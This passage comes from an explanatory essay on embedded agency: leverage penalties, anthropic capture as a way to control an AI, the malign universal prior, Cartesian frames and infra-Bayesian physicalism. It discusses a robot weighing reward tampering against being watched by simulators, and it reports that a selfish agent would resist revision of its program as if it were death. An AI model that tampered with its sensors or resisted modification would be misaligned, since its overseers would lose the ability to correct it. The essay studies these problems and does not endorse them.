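Some people have unusual influence, so a good penalty must let them find this out. The robot in the building with a million rooms starts with odds of a million to one against being in the control room. Suppose it sees a sign reading "control room", and the chance of an ordinary room having that sign is one in a billion. The odds are now 1,000 to 1 in favour.

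*Pascal's Muggle* applies the same test to humanity. About $10^{11}$ people have ever lived, and their choices might affect $10^{80}$ centuries of life if civilisation spreads through the galaxies we can reach. The penalty assigns a prior probability of roughly $10^{-68}$ to being in such a position. Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain about a million bits per second. If only people on the early Earth have experiences like ours, looking around a room provides enough evidence to overcome it.

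No human experience could provide enough evidence for a claim about a googolplex lives. Yudkowsky imagines someone who watches the stranger tear open the sky and still refuses to believe the claim. Later this person rejects a colleague's simple and well-tested theory of dark energy because it implies that humanity could have a googolplex descendants.

Such a person might still act sensibly. In the $10^{30}$ case, the penalised probability is $10^{-50}$. If the stranger provides evidence of $10^{25}$ to 1, the probability rises to about $10^{-25}$ and the expected number of lives saved is about $10^5$. You would then pay, while remaining almost certain that the money will do no good. Yudkowsky finds this odd and thinks that a person who saw the sky open should also ask whether the prior was wrong. This advice seems right for someone who set the prior by rough judgement, but it gives an ideal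 Bayesian agent no rule to follow.

If the penalty applies to locations in general, a bystander who overhears the offer should doubt the stranger about as much as you do, because being one of the few people standing beside the decision-maker is almost as unlikely as being the decision-maker. A penalty on influence alone would seem to let the bystander, who has no influence over the $10^{30}$ people, believe the stranger while you, with the same evidence, can't.

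### Bounded utility and negligible probabilities

An agent with bounded utility can refuse the stranger without any penalty on its beliefs. Suppose each life saved adds one unit of utility, up to a maximum of $10^{12}$. Paying is then worth at most $10^{-20} \times 10^{12} = 10^{-8}$ units. But if the maximum were $10^{25}$, paying would be worth up to 100,000 units. Any bound makes expected utility finite, but only a low enough bound prevents an unlikely hypothesis from dominating. The drawback of a low bound is that an agent with a maximum of $10^{12}$ is indifferent between saving $10^{12}$ people and saving $10^{30}$, even when it is certain that it can do either.

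*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) proposes disregarding sufficiently unlikely outcomes, but acknowledges that the threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. The result can also depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. With a threshold of $10^{-15}$, an agent would consider a danger with a probability of $10^{-12}$, but would ignore it if it listed the danger as a million variants with a probability of $10^{-18}$ each.

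### Anthropic capture

The agent might also be in a simulation. Suppose the lamp robot wants rewards and has 1,000 cycles left. Tending the lamp earns 800, and covering the sensor with a picture would earn 1,000. But the robot gives probability $q$ to the hypothesis that engineers are simulating it to test its behavior and will cut off its rewards if it tampers. Tampering is then worth $1{,}000(1-q)$ in expectation, so the robot tends the lamp if $q$ is above 0.2. If it also expects the engineers to give a robot that doesn't tamper an extra million units of reward, it tends the lamp whenever $q$ is above about 1 in 5,000.

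The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this anthropic capture and discusses it as a way to control a powerful AI. An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation may try to behave in ways its simulators would reward. The method depends on the AI's goal. If the robot cares only about lamps outside any simulation, a simulated reward gives it no reason to behave differently.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives an extreme version that needs no simulators. For any computable policy, the paper constructs a universal prior that makes AIXI keep following that policy as long as the policy's expected reward doesn't fall too close to zero. The prior gives a large weight to worlds in which any departure from the policy ends all reward, and AIXI never tests this dogmatic belief.

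### Can simulated people influence the universal prior?

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reflective oracles, argued that such influence could arise without anyone designing the prior for it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument, which has five main premises:

1. The universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can simulate a whole universe for as long as it likes.
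2. In some universes with short programs, intelligent life evolves and gains control of much of its surroundings.
3. Some of these inhabitants realise that agents elsewhere may use the universal prior to make important decisions, and want to influence those decisions.
4. They can work out which parts of their universe the shortest programs would read out as predictions, and control what happens there.
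5. If they use those places to reproduce another agent's percepts, programs that read them out can get as much weight as programs that describe the agent's world directly.

The inhabitants could then predict accurately for a long time and give a false prediction just before an important decision.

The fifth premise is about the number of bits needed to specify a location. Suppose the lamp robot's universe and the inhabitants' universe each take 200 bits to describe. An honest program needs another 150 bits to locate the robot's sensor, for a total of 350. A program for the other universe needs 30 bits to specify where to read. The inhabitants must also divide their effort among all the agents they want to influence. If they choose $2^{90}$ data streams and give each an equal share, specifying the robot's stream takes another 90 bits. The total is 320, so the inhabitants' program gets $2^{30}$,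 or about a billion, times as much weight as the honest one. If they had to cover $2^{150}$ streams, the honest program would have more weight by the same factor.

Xu gives reasons to expect the smaller number. The inhabitants can ignore every data stream that doesn't guide an important decision, which Xu guesses is worth a factor of 1,000. They can also concentrate on agents whose universal Turing machine gives the inhabitants' own universe a short program, for another factor of a million to a billion. Xu estimates that 10 to 1,000 bytes might specify a suitable universe, a starting state and a place to read. The conclusion is very sensitive to these guesses. But even if the inhabitants' hypothesis had $2^{30}$ times less weight than its rival, they could still influence an agent with unbounded utility. If they falsely predict that pressing a button will light $10^{12}$ lamps, the prediction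 adds about 1,000 lamps to the button's expected value.

### Objections to the argument

Xu argues that in this case a program doesn't need extra bits to specify the moment when it stops predicting correctly, because the inhabitants choose that moment and their choice follows from the same short program that produced them.

Wyeth (2025) argues in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* that this answer is incomplete. A hypothesis still has to specify when the interference happens, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. Each time such a moment passes without interference, the hypothesis loses weight. If it predicts interference with probability 0.1 at each important decision, 50 decisions without interference reduce its weight by a factor of about 200. Wyeth expects an agent to learn eventually that nobody will interfere, but the possibility of interference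 could affect its decisions for many years first.

Other objections are that the inhabitants never see what a program reads out of their universe, and that the simplest places to read, such as one cell from the beginning of time, may be out of their reach. Christiano responds that honest programs are also complicated, since they have to read one particular camera on one planet. The inhabitants could also write to many places at once and need only a few of them to work.

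They would have to understand the prior well enough to exploit it, even though using it takes unlimited computation. A comment on *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) notes that the argument works only if understanding the prior takes less computing power than using it. One reply is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency. That makes a gap plausible here but doesn't show that one exists.

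Different civilisations might also want different things, so their influences could cancel out. Xu replies that the one with the shortest program could dominate, or that 100 equal rivals could agree to each act only 1% of the time. Wyeth thinks coordination is harder, since computable civilisations may have trouble reasoning about one another. He also doubts that many would care about influencing other universes.

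### The Cartesian part of the problem

Wyeth used to reject the argument because the inhabitants' program has to locate the agent just as an honest one does. He now thinks the inhabitants have an advantage. An honest program must distinguish the robot's sensor from every other place that data could come from, such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The inhabitants simulate only decision-makers, so their program gets part of this information from their interests. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that it is running on a computer, so it treats being inside a robot as a surprising coincidence that needs an explanation.

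An embedded agent could start from the fact that some physical system is computing its predictions. In the earlier example, suppose this fact saves 60 bits in specifying the location of the robot's sensor. The honest program's total then falls from 350 bits to 290, which is below the inhabitants' 320. The inhabitants' total doesn't fall, because they already used this fact when they chose whom to simulate.

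A review posted with Xu's essay also attributes the problem to Cartesian hypotheses, and argues that any sufficiently capable agent that has them and prefers simple explanations is at risk. On this view, a prior that penalises long running times would not be a reliable defence. Xu also considers choosing the universal Turing machine at random, so that the inhabitants couldn't tell which agents to target, but notes that they might predict the choice or cooperate across universes. Matolcsi (2024) goes further in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, saying that the argument doesn't really depend on Solomonoff induction. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

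### Weight and concern

How much probability a location deserves is a different question from how much the agent should care about what happens there. The mugging shows how the two can look alike. One agent accepts Hanson's penalty, so it gives the stranger's claim a probability of $10^{-50}$ and counts every life. Another gives it $10^{-20}$ but cares about average welfare, so it divides the benefit by $10^{30}$. Both value paying at $10^{-20}$ and refuse. But they disagree about a fact, namely whether the stranger has the power to save anyone. If the stranger's story implies that the sky will turn green tomorrow, the second agent considers this far more likely than the first does. (If an agent's weights only measure how much it cares about each world, the disagreement is harder to describe.)

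When an agent might be in a simulation, what it cares about can matter more than its probabilities. Suppose the robot is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation. If it is, only the left button lights the simulated lamp, and if it isn't, only the right button lights the real one.

| What the robot values | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| Its sensor reading "light" | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| A lit lamp, real or simulated | 0.999 | 0.001 |
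| A lit lamp outside any simulation | 0 | 0.001 |

The third robot presses the right button. If Christiano's inhabitants caused the robot's mistaken confidence, not caring about simulated lamps protects it. But it must be able to recognise which of its hypotheses involve a simulation, and this is another case of ontology identification.

A reader of Wyeth's essay suggests a related defence, in which the agent adopts a policy of not responding to simulators, so that they have no reason to simulate it. Another reader objects that the agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can choose a policy, and that those beliefs come from the prior the simulators are trying to influence.

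## Can agency be described without a fixed boundary or viewpoint?

For nearly every agent so far, the theorist decided which signals were percepts and which were actions before the agent began to learn. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring instead make the agent a stretch of memory that its environment computes. Scott Garrabrant treats the boundary between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide up the same possible worlds. Vanessa Kosoy describes the world from no particular viewpoint and has the agent search it for its own program. For each theory, we can ask what the agent is, where it is, what its utility function scores and what counts as one of its options.

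### An agent computed by its environment

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the boundary in stages. They start with an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step, its program $\pi_t$ outputs an action and the agent's next program. Each program must fit in a fixed amount of memory and finish within a fixed number of computing steps, but nothing outside the agent can change it.

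In the next stage, the agent's memory is part of the environment. The program outputs a proposed successor, $\pi'_{t+1}$, and the environment returns the program that runs next, $\pi_{t+1}$. The two may differ if radiation flips a bit or an engineer installs an update. Separate channels for actions and percepts are no longer necessary, because the environment can read motor commands from the agent's memory and write sensor readings into it.

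No reward-seeking agent of this kind can do as well in the long run as every other agent in every environment. For any program, we can define an environment that always gives that program a reward of 0 and every other program a reward of 1.

At this stage a computer outside the world still runs the program, however long the calculation takes. In the last stage the environment runs the program, so the laws of the environment determine how much computing the agent can do, and the theory no longer needs a time limit. The theory also covers cases like Soares's box of prizes, in which the heat from a calculation matters.

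Let $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$ be the probability that the agent's memory contains $\pi_t$ at step $t$, given what it contained before. If $u$ is the utility of the contents so far and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, the agent's value is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

and the best agent is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

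The set $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ contains every program of at most $\tilde l$ bits. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the first step, and the agent may grow afterwards.

AIXI's formula has a $\max$ for every cycle, but this one has a single $\max$, at the start. Everything later is a prediction about what the environment will do to some bits. For example, suppose two programs fit in the lamp robot's memory. The first always keeps the lamp lit, but after each step there is a 10% chance that its memory becomes corrupted and the lamp stays out from then on. The second uses some of its memory to check for errors. It keeps the lamp lit only 80% of the time, but its chance of corruption is 1%. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the programs are worth

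$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.9} \approx 5.3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.8}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.99} \approx 7.3$$

The second is the better agent. Neither program has to contain the utility function that we use to compare them.

Orseau and Ring's example uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. In the best-known one, Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either live or dead. The agent begins as a pattern in a square of cells, 100 cells wide if $\tilde l$ is 10,000. Part of the pattern is its "heart", and utility is 1 at each step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Small travelling patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting pattern whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to detect and avoid gliders.

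Once the grid starts running, the agent's cells and the surrounding cells affect each other, and there may soon be no clear line between them. From then on, $\pi_t$ only selects the part of the grid that the utility function scores. This part can move with the heart if the heart drifts away from its original cells, or it can be the whole grid, in which case the goal could be to have as many live cells as possible.

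The agent in this theory has no options of its own. According to Orseau and Ring, only the processes that set the starting program $\pi_1$, such as programmers, make a genuine choice, and the programmers are themselves part of the environment. This avoids the problem of an agent that must calculate the effects of its own calculations, because we work out the value of each starting program and pick the best, whether or not it reasons about itself.

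Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. A simple case from the Game of Life supports their doubt. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes if nothing touches it, so if the heart is such a block and gliders never arrive, a block in an otherwise empty square is already an optimal agent. Whether the best agent has to be intelligent depends entirely on $\rho$, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know too little about the $\rho$ of our own universe. They also concede that their framework makes it harder to reason about an agent's actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview by Filan (2022), Kosoy says that Orseau and Ring's solution had problems and didn't really take off.

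### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, keep the boundary but let us move it. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ has three parts:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

$A$ is the set of the agent's options, and $E$ is the set of the environment's options. If the agent takes option $a$ and the environment takes $e$, the result is the world $a \cdot e$. We can write a frame as a table with a row for each $a$ and a column for each $e$.

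Suppose two robots each have a button that toggles the same lamp, which starts out dark. With the left robot as the agent, the frame is

| | Right robot presses | Right robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| Left robot presses | Both press; lamp out | Only left presses; lamp lit |
| Left robot waits | Only right presses; lamp lit | Neither presses; lamp out |

Under Garrabrant's definitions, an agent can ensure a fact if some row contains only worlds where the fact is true, and can prevent it if some row contains only worlds where it is false. The left robot can ensure that it presses its button and can also prevent this, so it controls whether it presses. It can neither ensure nor prevent the lamp being lit, because each row contains one world with the lamp lit and one with it out.

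An agent can observe a fact if its choice can depend on that fact. More exactly, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, it must have an option, possibly one of those two, that gives the same world as $a_0$ if the fact is true and the same world as $a_1$ if it is false. The left robot in the table can't observe what the right robot does, because it has no option such as "press only if the right robot waits". If we give it a view of the other button, the frame gains two rows, "do the same as the right robot" and "do the opposite". The left robot can now observe the right robot's choice, and it can ensure that the lamp is lit by doing the opposite.

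The definition doesn't mention a sensor or a percept. It also implies that no agent can observe a fact it controls, as long as the environment has at least one option. To observe whether it presses its own button, the left robot would need an option that amounts to "wait if I press, and press if I wait", which is impossible.

The same two robots and lamp allow several boundaries:

| Agent | Its options | Environment's options | Can it ensure a lit lamp? |
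|---|---|---|---|
| Left robot | Press or wait | Right robot presses or waits | No |
| Right robot | Press or wait | Left robot presses or waits | No |
| Both robots, as a team | All four combinations | Only one | Yes |
| One program that runs both robots | Both press or neither does | Only one | No |
| A bystander | Only one | All four combinations | No |

The left and right robots' frames are the same table with rows and columns exchanged. In this theory, observing something means being able to respond to it, which is different from knowing about it. Oddly, the bystander can "observe" everything, because it has only one option and any policy that depends on a fact comes down to that option. The team can bring about any of the four worlds but can't observe anything that varies.

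The answer also depends on how finely we describe the worlds. If we record only whether the lamp is lit, both options of the program that runs both robots lead to "out". Garrabrant and colleagues treat frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns, so the program has just one option here. The left robot still has two, because its rows are "out, lit" and "lit, out".

To compare frames, they use pairs of functions called morphisms. If $D = (B, F, \star)$ is another frame, a morphism from $C$ to $D$ consists of $g : A \to B$ and $h : F \to E$ such that

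$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every $a$ in $A$ and $f$ in $F$. For example, there is a morphism from the left robot's frame to the team's. The function $h$ sets the right robot to "wait", and $g$ turns each of the left robot's options into a team option in which the right robot waits. The team can therefore do anything the left robot could do with an idle partner. Garrabrant and colleagues also define when one agent is a subagent of another. This covers a robot that belongs to a team, and it also covers a robot that has made a commitment, which is a subagent of its earlier self because it has fewer options.

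A frame can include worlds in which the agent never gets to act. If we add a column in which an anvil crushes the left robot before it can act, every row has the same world in that column. The robot no longer controls whether it presses, but it can still ensure that it presses unless the anvil falls.

Frames contain no probabilities or utilities, although we can add a utility function over the worlds. They also take the agent's options as given. A frame is the kind of function that Emmy, the embedded agent described by Demski and Garrabrant, doesn't have. If the robots share a program, the left one can't be the only one to press, yet its table includes the world in which it is. The theory helps us compare boundaries once we have drawn them, but we can't use it to find out which rows describe things that a deterministic machine could really have done.

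### When does a world run a program?

If an agent is a program, it is wherever the world runs that program, so locating it requires a definition of "runs". Suppose the agent and the world model are both Turing machines. We can draw each as a diagram of states joined by arrows, with each arrow labeled by the symbol the machine reads, the symbol it writes and the way it moves along its tape. Under a strict definition, the world runs the agent if the world's diagram contains matching arrows, so that whenever the agent goes from state $p$ to state $p'$, the world goes from a partner of $p$ to a partner of $p'$ by an arrow with the same label.

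This definition lets the world stop running the agent after a calculation ends, but not during it, so an anvil could never interrupt the robot's thinking. A weaker definition allows other steps between the steps of the agent's calculation, so the rest of the world can act while the agent is calculating and may stop it halfway.

Both definitions depend on how the program happens to be written, so they could exclude a robot that always gives the same answers as the program but computes them by different steps. We could instead accept any program that computes the same function, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a world contains one.

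In 2021, Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed another approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism. Roughly, they count the universe as running a program if the state of the universe depends on the program's output. Making this precise requires a different kind of hypothesis.

### Hypotheses that leave some things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Like Wyeth and Hutter's Choquet agent, an infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the left button lights the lamp with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 and the right button does so with probability 0.5, the agent presses the right one.

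Kosoy told Filan that the purpose is to deal with a true environment that isn't among the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent that is wrong about one part of the world can end up wrong about another part that it could have predicted. Suppose the lamp robot also has a faulty second sensor. Its lamp sensor always reads "light", and the faulty one reads "dark" 90% of the time. The robot has two hypotheses:

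- The lamp sensor always reads "light", and the faulty sensor behaves like a fair coin.
- The lamp sensor reads "light" 80% of the time, and the faulty sensor reads "dark" 90% of the time.

After 100 typical readings from each sensor, the odds are about two million to one for the second hypothesis, because it predicts the faulty sensor much better. The robot then expects its lamp sensor to read "dark" a fifth of the time, though it never does.

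An infra-Bayesian robot can consider the hypothesis "the lamp sensor always reads 'light', and the other sensor may do anything", which is a set of environments. Kosoy says that if the true environment is anywhere in the set, the agent is guaranteed at least the expected utility it calculated for the worst case. Averaging over the set would bring back the ordinary Bayesian problem. Because infra-Bayesian hypotheses can stay incomplete, they suit an agent that is smaller than its world. Reflective oracles instead enlarge the agent's hypotheses until they include the agent.

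### The bridge transform

A physicalist hypothesis concerns the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world, neither of which is defined in terms of the agent's percepts. Let $\gamma$ be a list that assigns an output to every program the agent considers, and let $\Gamma$ be the set of all such lists. Most of these lists contain false claims, such as $7 \times 9 = 42$. Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible physical histories $\phi$. A hypothesis $\Xi$ is a set of distributions over pairs $(\gamma, \phi)$, where the probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than one.

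The bridge transform works out which programs the universe runs. It adds a third item to each pair, a set $\alpha$ of the lists that the physical world does not rule out. If every list in $\alpha$ gives the same output for a program, the universe runs that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) illustrates this with $7 \times 9$. If one list in $\alpha$ gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the universe can depend on the answer, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or arranged objects in seven rows of nine.

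A distribution $\omega$ over triples $(\gamma, \alpha, \phi)$ belongs to the transform of $\Xi$ if it meets two conditions:

1. The list $\gamma$ is always a member of $\alpha$.
2. Take any function $s$ that replaces each list with a list. Apply $s$ to the $\gamma$ in every triple, delete the triples whose new list isn't in $\alpha$, and then drop $\alpha$. The result must be a distribution in $\Xi$.

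The second condition means that if the universe doesn't run a program, we must be able to change the program's output without contradicting what the hypothesis implies about physics.

Suppose the only program is the lamp robot's, $G$, which outputs "press" or "wait", and the hypothesis leaves the output completely open. If the lamp is lit exactly when $G$ outputs "press", we can't change the output without changing whether the lamp is lit, so the universe runs $G$. But if the lamp is lit whatever $G$ outputs, the universe may not be running $G$.

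Some cases fall in between. Suppose the lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if $G$ outputs "press" and 0.2 if it outputs "wait". The two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "lit" and 0.1 for "out". The probability that the universe doesn't run $G$ can therefore be at most 0.3.

The transform also improves on the definitions that compare diagrams. If a hypothesis implies that two programs always have the same output, a universe that runs one of them counts as running the other.

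An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis doesn't work here, because the transform then implies that the universe runs more or less every program. Suppose the hypothesis is a single distribution in which the lamp is always lit and $G$ outputs "press" or "wait" with probability one half each. The lamp doesn't depend on $G$. But if the universe didn't run $G$, we could change every "wait" to "press", giving "press" probability 1. The hypothesis allows only one half, so the second condition fails. The transform needs a hypothesis with what economists call Knightian uncertainty, one that allows every probability for "press" from 0 to 1.

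### Where the agent is, and what it wants

Kosoy explains to Filan that a physicalist agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe runs it. The agent should expect to perceive the inputs the program receives there. This replaces the usual bridge hypothesis. The agent can more or less ignore any hypothesis in which the universe never runs the program, since the agent's choices make no difference there.

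This changes which hypotheses count as simple. Kosoy asks what an agent should expect if someone throws a towel over its camera and every pixel turns black. A Cartesian agent needs only a few more bits to describe "when every pixel is black, the laws of physics change" than to describe ordinary physics. A physicalist agent has to describe the same condition in terms of particles and fields. One camera under one towel is very complicated in those terms, so the agent gives this hypothesis almost no weight. Kosoy and Appel expect the same feature to weaken Christiano's argument about simulators, because honest hypotheses no longer need many extra bits to specify the agent's location.

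The agent chooses among policies for $G$. To evaluate a policy, it keeps only the cases in which $G$ follows that policy on every input $G$ actually receives, and then takes the worst expected loss. As in updateless choice, a policy takes effect wherever the universe runs $G$. But Kosoy and Appel exclude copies with false memories, because an agent can't learn unless it trusts its memory.

Using a single distribution would cause a second problem. If the agent were certain that $G$ outputs "press", it would have no cases left to consider when it evaluated waiting. The expected loss over no cases is 0, so if all real losses are positive, the agent would prefer whichever action it was certain not to take.

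Loss is a function of which programs the universe runs and what they output. A selfish agent's loss depends on the inputs its own program receives. To make a robot want a lit lamp, we would have to define a lit lamp by a program that simulates one. The robot would then want the universe to run that program. According to Ogren, whether a brain or a supercomputer runs a program matters only through its effects on which other programs run. A robot that values only lamps outside simulations would therefore need a more complicated loss function.

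This removes the need for de Blanc's search for the best match between two models. The goal keeps its meaning when the agent changes its theory of physics, because the goal does not refer to physics. But someone still has to write the program that defines a lamp.

### The monotonicity principle

In the original theory, the bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program but can never rule one out, because any program might be running in some detail of the world that the agent hasn't examined. Since the agent assumes the worst, it acts as though every program it would rather not have running may already be running.

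The loss function must therefore be monotone. A larger $\alpha$ leaves more outputs open, so the universe runs less. The principle requires that

$$\text{if } \alpha \subseteq \alpha', \text{ then } L(\alpha) \le L(\alpha')$$

Running more programs can never make things worse. If we give the agent a loss function that breaks this rule, it behaves as though we had given it

$$L_{\max}(\alpha) = \max_{\beta \subseteq \alpha} L(\beta)$$

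For a monotone physicalist agent, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. If the agent is selfish, its own death is the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself never does harm. AIXI with negative rewards prefers death to a bad life, but a monotone agent can't have that preference.

The essay *Infra-Bayesianism Naturally Leads to the Monotonicity Principle* gives a grim example. An agent can create a person and torture them for a hundred years, and a child will then get an ice cream. Suppose we set the loss from the torture at 10 and the value of the ice cream at 1, and a second identical torture adds nothing:

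| | Loss if only the known programs run | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 9 | 9 |
| Refuse | 0 | 10 |

The agent accepts because, if it refuses, the worst case is that an identical torture is already happening somewhere, perhaps inside quarks, and nobody gets an ice cream.

The essay argues that this result follows not only from physicalism but also from worst-case reasoning combined with the assumption that each additional identical copy of an experience matters less. Many people find that assumption plausible. For example, if a computer simulates a suffering person and runs each step twice as a check, the suffering doesn't seem to double.

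Kosoy replies in the comments that worst-case reasoning leads to the principle only if the agent's uncertainty also allows anything to be running anywhere. An infra-Bayesian agent without that assumption could rule out the hidden tortures. This narrows the essay's argument, but the original form of physicalism does make the assumption, because it leads to good mathematical behaviour when the agent adopts a more detailed theory of physics. Kosoy thinks this behaviour may matter for learning but doesn't know whether it is necessary.

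Kosoy and Appel themselves call the principle odd, since people can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing. They consider that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that something may be wrong with the theory. They also consider that an agent might prefer death to a bad life because it can't rule out an afterlife, which would make the preference a matter of belief. Another option they consider is to accept the principle, which they suggest might do little harm in practice because creating suffering uses resources that could create something good. The essay strongly rejects this defence. The defence also doesn't help with the ice cream example, where the good outcome requires the suffering.

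### A version without monotonicity

Ogren presents a later version of the theory, with mathematics by Kosoy, that removes the principle by replacing the original bridge transform with a "conservative" one. Among the distributions the original allows, the new transform starts with those in which $\alpha$ is as large as possible, then adds those it needs to satisfy the second condition. In effect, the universe doesn't run a program unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. An agent with no reason to suspect hidden tortures would then give refusal a loss of 0.

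The change also gives selfish agents more possible goals. In the original theory, a selfish agent's loss depended only on its best-off copy, but in the new one it can depend on the other copies too.

The new, conservative transform lacks a property that the original had. When a hypothesis becomes more specific, the transform shouldn't add possibilities that it had ruled out. Suppose there is one possible physical history and one program, which outputs 1 or 2, and the hypothesis allows anything. The conservative transform then implies that the universe doesn't run the program. If the agent learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the universe does run the program, which it had previously ruled out.

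A physicalist agent can learn that a program is running, but it still can't become confident that a program isn't running anywhere. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Nobody has proved that physicalist agents come to act well, as theorists have for many Cartesian agents. Such a proof would also need assumptions like an uncorrupted memory, which an embedded agent can't take for granted.

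### What each theory must be given

| | Orseau and Ring | Cartesian frames | Infra-Bayesian physicalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the agent? | Bits in memory at the first step | A set of options | A program |
| Where is it? | In a chosen place at the start, and later in no definite place | On one side of a line we draw | Wherever the universe runs the program |
| What does utility score? | The contents of a window on the environment | The resulting world, if we add a utility function | Which programs run and what they output |
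| What counts as an option? | A starting program, for the designers | A row of the table | A policy for the program |
| What must we supply? | The window, a length limit and probabilities for the environment | The worlds, the rows and the columns | The agent's source code, a prior, and a loss function about programs |

The theories differ most clearly when the agent changes. Suppose engineers install a slightly revised program in the lamp robot overnight. In Orseau and Ring's theory, the revision is a change to the bits in memory. It matters only through its effect on $u$, so we don't have to decide whether tomorrow's robot is the same agent. With Cartesian frames, we can draw one table for a robot that lasts through the revision and another for a robot that ends tonight, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

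Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, if the robot knows that the new program gives the same output as the old one for every input, the universe is still running the old program. If the outputs differ, the universe may stop running it, at least on new inputs. Kosoy tells Filan that we can view modification as a special case of being destroyed. Under the original theory, a selfish robot would then rank the revision with death, its worst possible outcome, and try to prevent it. A robot whose loss function concerns only the lamp would have no such reason to resist, and would welcome the revision if it expected the new program to keep the lamp lit more often.
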